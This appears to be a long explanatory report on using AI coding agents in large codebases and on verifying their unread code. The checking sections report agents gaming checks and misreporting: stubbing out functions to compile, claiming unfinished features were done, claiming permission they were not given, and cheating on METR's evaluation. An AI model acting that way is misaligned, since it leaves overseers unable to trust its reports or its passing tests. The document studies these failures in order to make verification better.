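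METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) therefore calls this kind of trial unreliable for now. METR believes that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). METR (2026) has since surveyed people about the speed and value they gain from AI tools. It calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because respondents struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately, a weakness that its own first trial exposed.

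### New code against mature code

Other studies of productivity found large gains. In a GitHub trial, 95 developers each wrote a small web server, and those with Copilot finished about 55% faster. A field experiment with 4,867 developers at three organisations found that those with AI completed 26% more tasks a week. Michels and colleagues conjecture that these results are compatible with METR's slowdown because AI saves substantial time on new code but saves less, or even slows developers down, on mature code.

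The conjecture is plausible because the web server was new code with a clear goal, while METR's developers worked in old projects with many unwritten rules. It also fits the causes of trouble in large codebases, since most of them barely arise in an hour-old program.

But the studies differ in too many other ways to test it, and Michels and colleagues acknowledge that none was designed to. GitHub's trial used a much older model than METR's, on a task of about two hours, and its developers varied in experience. The field experiment counted tasks per week, whereas METR timed each task. METR's developers also knew their projects very well. They may have gained little because the code was mature, or because they could already do the work quickly, in which case a newcomer to the same projects might have gained a lot.

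The follow-up weakens the claim that gains reverse on mature code. The developers from the original study were still experienced maintainers, yet their estimate moved from a slowdown to a speedup within a year. If the new estimate is right, the slowdown had more to do with the tools of early 2025 than with mature code. The results don't bear on the claim that gains shrink on mature code, because METR had no comparison group working on new code.

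The benchmarks can't show whether agents save developers time either. Agents fail more often on them when they have to build something large, but a developer can still save time with an agent that often fails if she notices the failures quickly and the successes save her enough work. She can also lose time with an agent that often succeeds if she has to check every line.

A proper test would give the same developers similar tasks in new and mature code, randomly choose which tasks allow AI, and use one model throughout. Some developers would need to work on mature projects they had never seen, to separate the effect of the code's age from the effect of familiarity with it. Every developer would also have to do some tasks without AI, which many of METR's participants refused to do.

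## Getting agents to work in a large codebase

Much of what makes a large codebase hard for an agent lies in the code and the tools around it, which a team can change. The example is again the online shop with a million lines of code, whose programmers want to store prices in cents. The advice comes mostly from engineers describing what they had to fix when they ran agents on very large projects, so it rests more on experience than on experiments.

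### Preparing the code and the task

The shop's programmers should speed up the build and the tests first, because every later step relies on the agent learning quickly whether a change worked. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent gets the same sample every time, so it can tell whether its own edit broke something. Other agents get other samples, so together they cover the whole suite. Carlini also printed only a few lines of results and sent the rest to a log file, because long test output fills the context window.

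The agent then needs tools for finding code and a way to watch the program run. In *Harness Engineering*, Ryan Lopopolo describes a product that OpenAI's Codex wrote in full. Each agent could start its own copy of the app, click through it in a browser and search its logs. This let it check for itself whether it had met a request such as making a service start in under 800 milliseconds.

An agent has to read less code when the code is clearly divided. If the rest of the shop can reach prices only through a handful of functions, an agent working on the checkout can read those functions and skip the thousands of lines behind them. Lopopolo's team divided the code for each business area into fixed layers, and automatic checks rejected code that reached into a forbidden layer. The error messages included instructions for fixing the violation. Lopopolo writes that companies usually postpone such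 structure until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early.

Conventions that the code doesn't show, such as which function formats prices, belong in an instruction file. A single large file failed at OpenAI because it took up context needed for the task and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that points to a folder of documents, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

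The programmers should also split the work into changes that can be checked separately. For the shop, an agent could add a cents field beside the old price, fill it, compare the two for every product, switch the pages to it one at a time and finally delete the old field. If refunds then go wrong, the cause must be in one small change. It also helps to test the procedure on a few files first. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes using agents to translate a program of 1,448 files after trying the whole procedure on three of them.

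Agents on long jobs need notes outside the context window, because the harness's summaries gradually lose the user's rules. Carlini's agents each started with no memory of earlier sessions, so he told them to keep progress files up to date. When stuck on a bug, the agents often kept a list of the approaches that had failed. OpenAI's team saves plans in the repository, along with a log of progress and decisions.

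Helper agents can do much of the reading. An agent would have to read about 120,000 tokens to find out how forty files of 300 lines use prices. A helper with its own context window can read the files instead and return a few hundred tokens. Sumner had agents trace every field in his program's data structures and record in a table how long each had to stay in memory, so that later agents could look it up. A helper should return file names and line numbers along with its description, since Sam-Bodden's agent could answer few questions about code from plain-English summaries.

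When the context fills, starting a new session from the notes is safer than relying on repeated summaries. Cursor's Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that his agents still needed periodic fresh starts to combat "drift and tunnel vision".

Any of these steps can fail without an error message, but there are usually signs.

| Step | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Fast builds and tests | The agent spends hours running tests, or stops running them |
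| Search tools | It writes a function that the project already has |
| Clear interfaces | A price change alters files that have nothing to do with prices |
| Written conventions | Reviewers make the same comment on every pull request |
| Small changes | Nobody can tell which of several edits broke a test |
| Notes | A new session tries an approach that failed yesterday |
| Helper agents | The main agent opens the same files again after reading the report |
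| Fresh starts | The agent breaks a rule that the user gave at the beginning |

### Three ways to find code

Text search returns every line that contains a given string. It needs no preparation and always reflects the current code. But it misses code that uses another name for the same thing, as the shop's warehouse report does.

Embedding search looks for code whose meaning is similar to that of a question. Software splits the code into pieces, and a model turns each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with related meanings get similar lists. The tool converts the question the same way and returns the closest pieces, so a question about prices could turn up the warehouse report. But it returns only the top matches, perhaps ten, and an agent that has to change every relevant place can't tell whether the eleventh also mattered. The tool must also update its index whenever the code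 changes.

A code graph records which functions call each other and which files use which data. For example, an agent can start from the function that reads prices from the database and follow the links to a warehouse report, even if the report uses a different name for prices. The graph leaves out connections that aren't in the code, such as one to an accountant's spreadsheet.

The measured difference between text search and graphs is small. In ContextBench, the harness that maps the repository beat the one that uses ordinary shell commands by only four percentage points, and the two differed in other ways. The strongest models also handled the large projects in VEX-Bench, but its questions named a package, which gave the agents a word to search for. The shop's programmers could reasonably start with text search and add the other tools if agents keep missing code under unfamiliar names.

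In some languages the compiler can also find the code that needs changing. If the shop's programmers give prices their own type, Cents, any code that still treats them as decimals will no longer compile, and the error messages will list the places to change. Sumner used errors this way on a large scale. His translated program first produced about 16,000 of them, which his workflow saved to a file and divided among 64 agents. This method doesn't work in languages that don't check types before the program runs, and it misses the spreadsheet, which isn't compiled.

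### Running many agents at once

Agents that edit the same folder interfere with each other. About two minutes into Sumner's main run, one agent used a command in git, the program that stores the versions of a codebase, to set aside all unsaved changes. Another agent brought changes back, and an agent then ran a command that discards unsaved changes. Each command makes sense for someone working alone, but here it also affected the other agents' work.

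The usual remedy is to give each agent its own copy of the code, as Carlini did for his 16 agents. Sumner's repository was too big for 64 copies, so he made four (git worktrees), each with 16 agents. He banned slow commands and every git command except committing a specific file.

Agents also need to avoid doing the same task twice. In Carlini's system, an agent claims a task by adding a small text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, git rejects the later claim, and that agent has to choose another. Lin's agents at first all used a single shared file to claim work and check what the others were doing, with a lock to stop them writing at the same time. Agents held the lock too long or crashed while holding it, and twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would have. Locks probably worked better for Carlini because each task had its own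 file, so agents only got in each other's way if they wanted the same task.

Lin then dropped the lock and made an update fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. So he gave the agents different roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, workers complete them without coordinating with each other, and at the end of each cycle a judge determines whether to continue.

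At the end, the agents have to merge their changes. Cursor tried a separate role for merging and quality control, then removed it because it held up the workers. Carlini's agents often ran into merge conflicts and resolved most of them. But git only reports a conflict when two changes touch the same lines. If one agent converts the shop's checkout to cents while another adds a discount in decimals in a different file, git merges both, and only a test will reveal the problem.

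Adding agents doesn't help if the work can't be split among them. When Carlini's agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. To solve this, he used a test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve those few files, so each agent could look for a different bug.

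### Four large builds

Engineers at Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI have described four large pieces of software that agents wrote almost entirely.

| | C compiler | Web browser | OpenAI's internal product | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | January 2026 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | over 1 million | about 1 million, with tests and documents | 535,496 in Zig, about 1 million added in Rust |
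| Time | two weeks | about a week | five months | 11 days |
| Agents at once | 16 | hundreds | not given | about 64 |
| Cost | just under $20,000 | not given | not given | about $165,000 |
| People | one researcher | not given | three engineers, later seven | one engineer |
| Means of checking | existing test suites, real programs, GCC | no test results given | agents' own tests, users | existing test suite, original code |

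Carlini specified some of the design of a C compiler and then let Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on it in a loop, without internet access. The resulting compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as programs such as the database SQLite, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The "Almost" in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is fair, because Carlini kept writing new tests as he saw the agents make mistakes. Near the end, new features often broke old ones until he added stricter automatic checks.

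Carlini reported that the compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs it produced were less efficient than those from GCC with all optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems without full success, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

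Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed. He expects agents to take over much of the work of rewriting and translating programs, which makes design and stewardship more important for people.

Cursor used its planners, workers and judge to build a web browser from scratch, mostly with GPT-5.2. Lin reports that new agents could still understand the code and make progress once it had a million lines, and that hundreds of workers pushed changes to the same branch with few conflicts. His evidence that the browser works is a screenshot and a link to the code. He gives no test results, although Cursor could have tested the browser against web standards and existing browsers.

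He does not give the cost either, but says the agents used trillions of tokens. Sumner's port used about 79 billion tokens for $165,000, or roughly $2.10 per million. At that rate, one trillion tokens would cost about $2 million, though Cursor used another model and may have paid a different price. Willison was encouraged by the project. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), he recalls that he had recently predicted somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029.

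Another of Lin's experiments is closer to ordinary work. Agents spent three weeks moving part of Cursor's own product from one user-interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The new code passed the automated checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

OpenAI's engineers started building an internal product from an empty repository in August 2025 and made it a rule to write no code by hand. They described tasks, turned user complaints into criteria that an agent could test, and fixed the agents' environment when something went wrong. People could review pull requests but did not have to, and agents did nearly all the reviewing. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but he had no comparison group.

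At this pace, the engineers had little time to read the code. A million lines in about 1,500 pull requests is roughly 670 lines per pull request, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. Reading all of that at 300 lines an hour would have taken each engineer nearly eight hours a day.

The agents copied bad patterns already in the code, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It then wrote its preferences as rules and had agents search for violations and submit small fixes, most of which take a person under a minute to review. Lopopolo does not know whether the design will stay coherent over years, and he warns readers not to expect the same results without a similar investment. A commentary on Martin Fowler's site, also titled *Harness Engineering*, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it.

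Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and he was tired of the resulting leaks and crashes. He used Claude Fable 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, to port Bun to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

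Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and had it write a guide based on the result. Agents then translated every file without compiling anything, fixed the compiler errors, got the basic commands to run and worked through the failing tests. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two looked for reasons why it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning. At one point, agents got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and added long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject such comments, and the problem stopped within hours.

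Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could run against both versions. On Linux the suite has about 60,000 tests, and Sumner reports that the agents skipped or deleted none. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner read much of the code himself, side by side with the original, and merged the port on 14 May, when every test passed on all six platforms.

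By July he knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, an assertion (a check that something is true) always runs the code inside it. The agents chose a Rust version that the compiler removes from the finished product, and in one place this also removed a necessary step. Test versions of Bun worked correctly because they keep the assertions.

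Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, is the harshest critic. Andrew Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so he isn't neutral, but he raises a good question. If the test suite was good enough to justify accepting a million lines that people had not fully reviewed, why had it missed so many bugs in the Zig version? Part of the answer is that Rust's compiler now catches many of the memory errors that the tests missed. It can't do this in the blocks where Rust relaxes its memory checks, which hold about 4% of the new code, and it would not have caught the vanishing assertion. Kelley also notes that Sumner doesn't say how long the new code takes to compile, which matters for the agents that will maintain it.

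The port has held up reasonably well so far. Claude Code has run on it since June, which Willison confirmed by finding 563 Rust file names in his own copy. Prisma, a company that runs customers' apps on Bun, had memory leaks and lost database connections with the old version, and found that the port handled the same situations perfectly. Bun released the port as stable on 20 August (Bun, 2026). In early September, Bun released fixes for another 202 issues, which the port had not necessarily caused. It then had to repair two regressions, at least one of which the September release had introduced.

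### How the builds differ from ordinary product work

All four accounts come from companies that sell the model or the tool, and companies are less likely to publish failed builds. The best-supported results come from the two projects where something outside the agents defined correct behaviour. Carlini had GCC and the compiler test suites, and Sumner had the old Bun and its tests. Both could also break the work into thousands of small failures and have agents keep fixing them until none remained.

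That may explain much of the contrast with RepoMod-Bench, where agents never saw the tests and translated large programs poorly. Sumner also used a stronger model and spent far more, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the tests.

Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people underrate the Bun port when they say it was easy because the old version existed. He thinks agents can produce highly complex software for anyone who can build a way to verify it and give proper direction. This is plausible, but the browser and OpenAI's product are weaker evidence for it than the port, because neither account includes a count of faults. OpenAI's product is the closest of the three to ordinary product code, since engineers had to decide what it should do as they went. But it was only five months old, and it began as an empty folder that they could arrange to suit agents.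 The shop has years of history, including a spreadsheet that nobody documented.

For the change to cents, the shop's programmers are in a position more like Sumner's, because they can run last year's orders through the old and new versions and investigate every difference larger than a rounding error. A new loyalty discount has no old version to compare it with, so somebody has to decide what each customer should pay before an agent can test it.

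## Checking a program that nobody has read

Suppose the shop's owners decide that customers who have spent at least €500 in the past year get a 10% loyalty discount. An agent writes the code, nobody reads it, and it has two faults. It gives the discount only to customers who have spent more than €500, so someone who has spent exactly €500 pays full price. The agent also changed the checkout but not the refund page, so a customer who pays €11.25 for a €12.50 T-shirt and returns it gets €12.50 back.

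The programmers can still find both faults, because every check compares the program with some other idea of what it should do. But no check can reveal a mistake that is also in that idea.

### Running the program and checking types

A programmer can log in as a customer with €800 of past orders and check whether the T-shirt costs €11.25. This rules out crashes, missing features and glaring mistakes, but it covers only what she thinks to try. She would find the refund fault if she returned the shirt, and the other fault only if she picked a customer who had spent exactly €500.

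People learn much more from running a program when they use it for real work. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, write new versions of ten Linux utilities from their manuals. The agents could not look at the originals or run them. One of the utilities was make, which builds programs from source code. The new make passed all its agent-written tests and went through more than 20 rounds of agent review, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it. Adding the missing features took about another week.

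Willison now values regular use of a program above its tests and documentation. An agent can produce a project with a hundred commits and thorough tests in half an hour, and he can't tell by looking whether anybody took care over it, even when the project is his own. He would rather have a vibe-coded tool that its owner has used every day for two weeks than a project like that.

A type checker finds code that uses the wrong kind of value, such as a page that still passes decimals instead of cents, even if no test runs that code. It can't find either discount fault, because €500.00 and €500.01 are both valid amounts and the refund page returns a valid price.

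### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

Unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program, find faults in the cases they cover and reveal nothing about the others. Suppose the agent that wrote the discount also wrote these tests, with all amounts in cents:

```python
def test_discount():
    assert price_to_pay(total=1250, spent=80000) == 1125

def test_no_discount_at_500():
    assert price_to_pay(total=1250, spent=50000) == 1250
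```

Both tests pass, but the second takes its expected result from the agent's misreading of the rule, so it will fail only when somebody corrects the code.

Even a test without such a mistake may have nothing to do with the problem. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of an agent that fixes how dates appear in different languages and then tests that the output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the fix. To find out how common this is, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol 110 real bug reports, recorded every check it ran after its first edit, and ran the same checks on the original code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the buggy code. Such a check can still reveal a regression, but it can't show that the bug is gone. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its fix with no better evidence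 than checks like these.

Some of the other checks were too narrow. Of the ones that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's fix, 26.9% would have failed on the developers' own fix, so they tested details specific to the agent's solution.

Xu and Wu then tried telling the agent, after each passing check, whether the check would also have passed on the buggy code. The share of runs without real evidence was 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when the agent received only a general reminder. The better tests made the results easier to judge, but the agent fixed about as many bugs either way, 66.8% against 66.0%. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) had similarly found that asking agents for more or fewer tests made no detectable difference to how many bugs they fixed.

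Agents may also write tests that avoid the part most likely to fail. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment service that always returns "refunded". *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), a study of 1.2 million commits, found that coding agents were more likely than other authors to add mocks to tests. In the Linux experiment, the agents' version of the text viewer `less` accepted eleven options but ignored them. The fault remained after four rounds of review and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

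One way to test the tests is to break the code on purpose, for example by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and see whether any test fails. This is called mutation testing, and *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends it especially when one agent writes both the code and the tests. Some altered versions behave exactly like the original, so a change that no test catches doesn't always mean there is a gap in the suite. Mutation testing would expose the empty tests with less effort, but not the wrong test at €500. That test fails when "more than" is changed to "at least" in the code, so the suite would look thorough at €500 even though its test there is wrong.

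### Tests the agent has not seen

If somebody other than the agent writes the hidden tests, for instance from the acceptance tests in a specification, the code and the tests won't share the agent's misreading. The agent also can't fit its code to tests it never sees. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment on models' fixes that had already passed tests generated by another AI system. Of these, 50 of 229 fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) then failed hidden tests. Both models are old, but the experiment shows how much a passing suite can miss. A test is no longer hidden once the agent uses its failure message to revise the code.

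Hidden tests can also be too weak. SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull requests that fixed the original bugs, where developers wrote them to check one particular fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote tests for code around each fix that the old tests did not run, then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed, and then wrote tests to reject them. Of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had been counted as correct, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

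In one task, the program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The official test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. The logic was wrong in 47, another 35 handled the main case but missed others, and only 7 had a type mismatch like the one with the password. Type checks would probably have caught few of the 100.

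The estimate of one in five may be a little high. Stronger tests can reject correct code, and Yu and colleagues found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the official fix. They corrected these tests, but leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the count to 1,683 patches, or 15%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found an average of 7.8% for three systems and 12.75% for an early GPT-4 agent. The patches date from 2025 or before, and newer agents may do better. But every estimate is well above zero, even though these patches could be checked with good tests prepared in advance.

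Tests also can't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a study in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models without being told who had written them. They would have refused to merge roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some of the refused patches did not fix the bug, some broke other code, and some were badly written. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a sample of human fixes that the projects had merged. METR adjusted for this, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted, for example, would score 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores.

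The agents METR tested had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, so METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to write acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Agents also sometimes pass the check without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

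| Runs with cheating counted as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It could calculate three of them only by examining how the model had reached its results. A user who sees only that the tests passed is in effect relying on the figure in the last row.

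### Random inputs and older versions

In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates thousands of inputs to look for an exception, so the programmer doesn't have to think of every case. For the shop, one rule might be that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid. The tool would buy and return random baskets, and the first discounted basket would reveal the fault. It would miss the €500 fault unless the programmer also thought to write a rule about who qualifies.

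A fuzzer needs no rule for correct behavior, because it feeds a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and watches for crashes and hangs. Modern fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and build new inputs from those that reach new parts. Shafique and colleagues fuzzed their ten agent-written utilities and the latest human-written versions the same way. They found 5 distinct failures in the agents' programs and 19 in the human-written ones. The agents could not fuzz their own programs beforehand, so the test stayed hidden from them. Three of the five failures came from outside libraries that the human-written versions also used.

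This is good evidence that carefully supervised agents can write sturdy programs, but weak evidence about loose prompting, because the researchers wrote detailed instructions for every stage and put each program through repeated review. Fuzzing also doesn't detect wrong answers. The agents' version of the FTP client tnftp avoided one crash because it never enabled support for international characters, but it therefore silently drops accented letters typed at its prompt, which a user would probably call a bug.

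The shop could check its switch to cents by comparing the new version's results with the old version's. For the discount, such a comparison could confirm only that customers below €500 still pay what they paid before. The old version may also be wrong. In the Linux experiment, the manual, the old tests and the original program sometimes conflicted, and a person had to decide which to follow.

### A second model as reviewer

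A second model can review code that no person has read, including code that no test runs. In the Linux experiment, fresh agents reviewed each program for security problems and built inputs to test any suspicious lines. In the file viewer less, their work exposed more than 200 uses of uninitialized memory. In the FTP client tnftp, an agent noticed that a hostile server could send text that the user's terminal would treat as commands.

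These reviews were uneven. Four rounds failed to catch a missing option in the search tool grep. Another round produced a false report of a fault in grep, an agent changed the code in response, and the change had to be undone in the next round. Repeating the review helped, but it did not reveal that make could hardly build anything.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how often the two miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 30% of what got past the first, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% get through. If they miss exactly the same faults, 30% get through and the second review catches nothing new. Most pairs will be somewhere in between. For example, if the second misses 60% of the faults the first missed, 18% get through.

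*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how independently programs written by language models fail. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems, and several programs voted on each answer. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. If reviewers behaved the same way, two different models would miss about 21% of faults, and two copies of one model would miss about 24% or more. This is a rough guess, since writing and reviewing are different tasks.

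People tend to make the same mistakes as each other too. In a classic experiment described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without talking to each other. Their versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, although later work suggested that combining such versions can still be worthwhile.

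Amazon's Kiro team therefore runs its AI reviewers on different models, as Inside IT reports. But different models still have the same gaps when they work from the same information. No reviewer will object to a change that breaks the accountants' spreadsheet if nothing in the repository mentions the spreadsheet. In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Ayende argues similarly that a reviewing agent only moves the problem up a layer, since somebody still has to specify exactly what the system should do. He is right about the refund rule, which the request never mentioned. But the agents that reviewed tnftp found a real danger that nobody had specified, so review by models can still be useful.

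Adding reviewers can also do harm. The Kiro team describes how a reviewer warned of a rare case, an agent added code to handle it, and the next reviewer found another rare case in the new code. After five rounds, ten lines of code had grown into a small system that nobody needed.

### Staged release and formal proof

In a staged release, the shop gives the discount to 1% of customers first and watches for errors and complaints before extending it. This can reveal problems that appear only with real customers and data, but it works badly for rare faults. If the shop takes 100,000 orders a month, 1% is 1,000 orders, and a fault that affects one order in 5,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among them. A staged release also misses faults that nobody reports, and customers who receive €1.25 too much for a returned T-shirt are unlikely to complain.

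Ball lets his agents release changes but not write to the database. One of his readers pointed out that an agent could still cause database writes by turning on a feature flag, a switch that enables part of a program for some users. Teams often use these flags to control staged releases, so the newly enabled code may never have handled real traffic.

Formal proof is the strongest check for what it covers. A programmer writes a mathematical statement about the program, and software verifies a proof that the statement holds for every possible input, not just those somebody tried. For the discount, the statement might be that every customer pays either the full price or 90% of it, rounded to the nearest cent. The shop's faulty checkout satisfies this, because the statement doesn't specify who gets the discount. If the programmers add that customers with €500 or more pay 90%, the proof will fail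 until somebody corrects the code. If they write "more than €500" by mistake, the faulty code will pass. The refund page can still pay out too much, because none of these statements cover refunds.

Coding agents have written compilers that come with proofs of correctness. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), researchers tested two of these compilers with random programs and had agents audit their code. They found defects despite the proofs, and agents repaired every defect found.

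### Whether people can stop reading

Ball demands "irrefutable proof" from agents, and he calls this the practice most likely to make programmers ten times as productive. He doesn't give a full argument against reading code, but his view, like that of others who rely on heavy testing, seems to need four premises.

Checking a program without reading it assumes that only the program's behaviour matters. That is reasonable for a tool that one person will use for a month. But the shop will keep changing its code for years, and METR's maintainers turned down some working patches because of how they were written. Ball's reader who still reviews architecture has the same worry. The evidence that agents need tidy code is weaker, since Claude Code solved as many tasks in messy programs as in clean ones when researchers compared the two. People who expect agents to do all future maintenance can therefore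 defend the assumption better than people who expect to step in themselves.

They also have to assume that checks find faults at least as well as a reader does. They have some good evidence for this. Fuzzing found 19 failures in the original Linux utilities, which people had maintained for decades. Reading the discount's diff might not reveal the refund fault either, because the refund page isn't in it. But the impressive results come from projects with an outside standard, such as real software to build or an existing test suite, and even Sumner's port of Bun had at least 19 regressions after passing its whole suite. Shafique and colleagues inspected the agents' code but did not measure how many faults a human reviewer would have found, so their results can't show whether reading would have found more.

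Some enthusiasts support this premise by comparing agents to compilers, whose machine code nobody reads. *Worth Reading* (2026) answers that compilers are deterministic and, after decades of fixes, nearly free of bugs, and that AI tools are neither. The bugs matter more, because a team that has tested its code doesn't need the agent to write the same code again. A compiler also starts from a program that already specifies how to handle a refund, while the agent had only a sentence about a discount and had to decide the rest itself.

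The third premise, that evidence supplied by the agent can be trusted, is the weakest of the four. Nearly half of the passing checks that Xu and Wu compared would have passed without the fix, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating. Agents in the Linux experiment said they had finished features they had only sketched, and claimed permission to skip others when nobody had given it. Ball's proofs may be more reliable, because his agents can show a change working in the live system, but he doesn't say how often a proof has turned out to be wrong. Asking for proof makes more sense if a separate program reruns it, first on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the new.

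Somebody has to answer for code that nobody has read. Willison (2025) wanted developers to understand any code they put their name to. He has since stopped reviewing every line himself, and describes the risk as a "normalization of deviance" because each time unread code turns out to be right, he is more likely to trust the next piece at the wrong moment. Three Dots Labs, a software training company, argues that the amount of code a team can generate matters less than the amount it can take accountability for. It also warns that people who read only the tests are hoping the agent did not forget any edge cases or side effects.

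The Kiro team has the most clearly defined alternative to reading every change. Its members planned to read them all but gave up within a day. Three developers and their agents merged 1,000 pull requests in one week, and the team now spends about a fifth of its time on the system that checks them. The system merges simple changes automatically, and a person decides on the rest. If somebody asks about a change, the team shows a log of what each reviewer found, how the agents resolved it and which tests passed. A person is accountable for that log.

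This is a form of responsibility, and it probably suits a team that has the resources to maintain such a system, but it is narrower than what Willison asked for in 2025. With a log, the shop's programmers could show that they had checked the discount before release. If nobody had thought to test a refund, the log would contain only passes, and the programmers would have to read the code to find out why the shop was refunding customers too much.

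## Human review when agents write faster than people read

If a programmer's agents write 5,000 new lines of code in a day, she needs nearly 17 hours to read them at 300 lines an hour, a reasonable pace for careful reading. Even at twice that pace, she needs more than eight hours. She has to slow the agents down or leave much of the code unread.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company. The average developer changed 12,505 lines in April 2026, up from 5,246 a month in early 2025. Reading all of it at 300 lines an hour would have taken about 42 hours per developer per month, up from 17. That is roughly a quarter of a working month. The company could have read everything by giving up much of the time its agents saved, but it chose to read less.

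### What one company's reviewers did

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from cutting work into smaller pieces. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

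AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and output rose across the company in the same months. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares each developer only with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold gain. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the second figure could be due to chance. This supports the conjecture by Michels and colleagues that AI helps less with mature code, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

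The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. People reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests, and AI reviewers covered most of the rest.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
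| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

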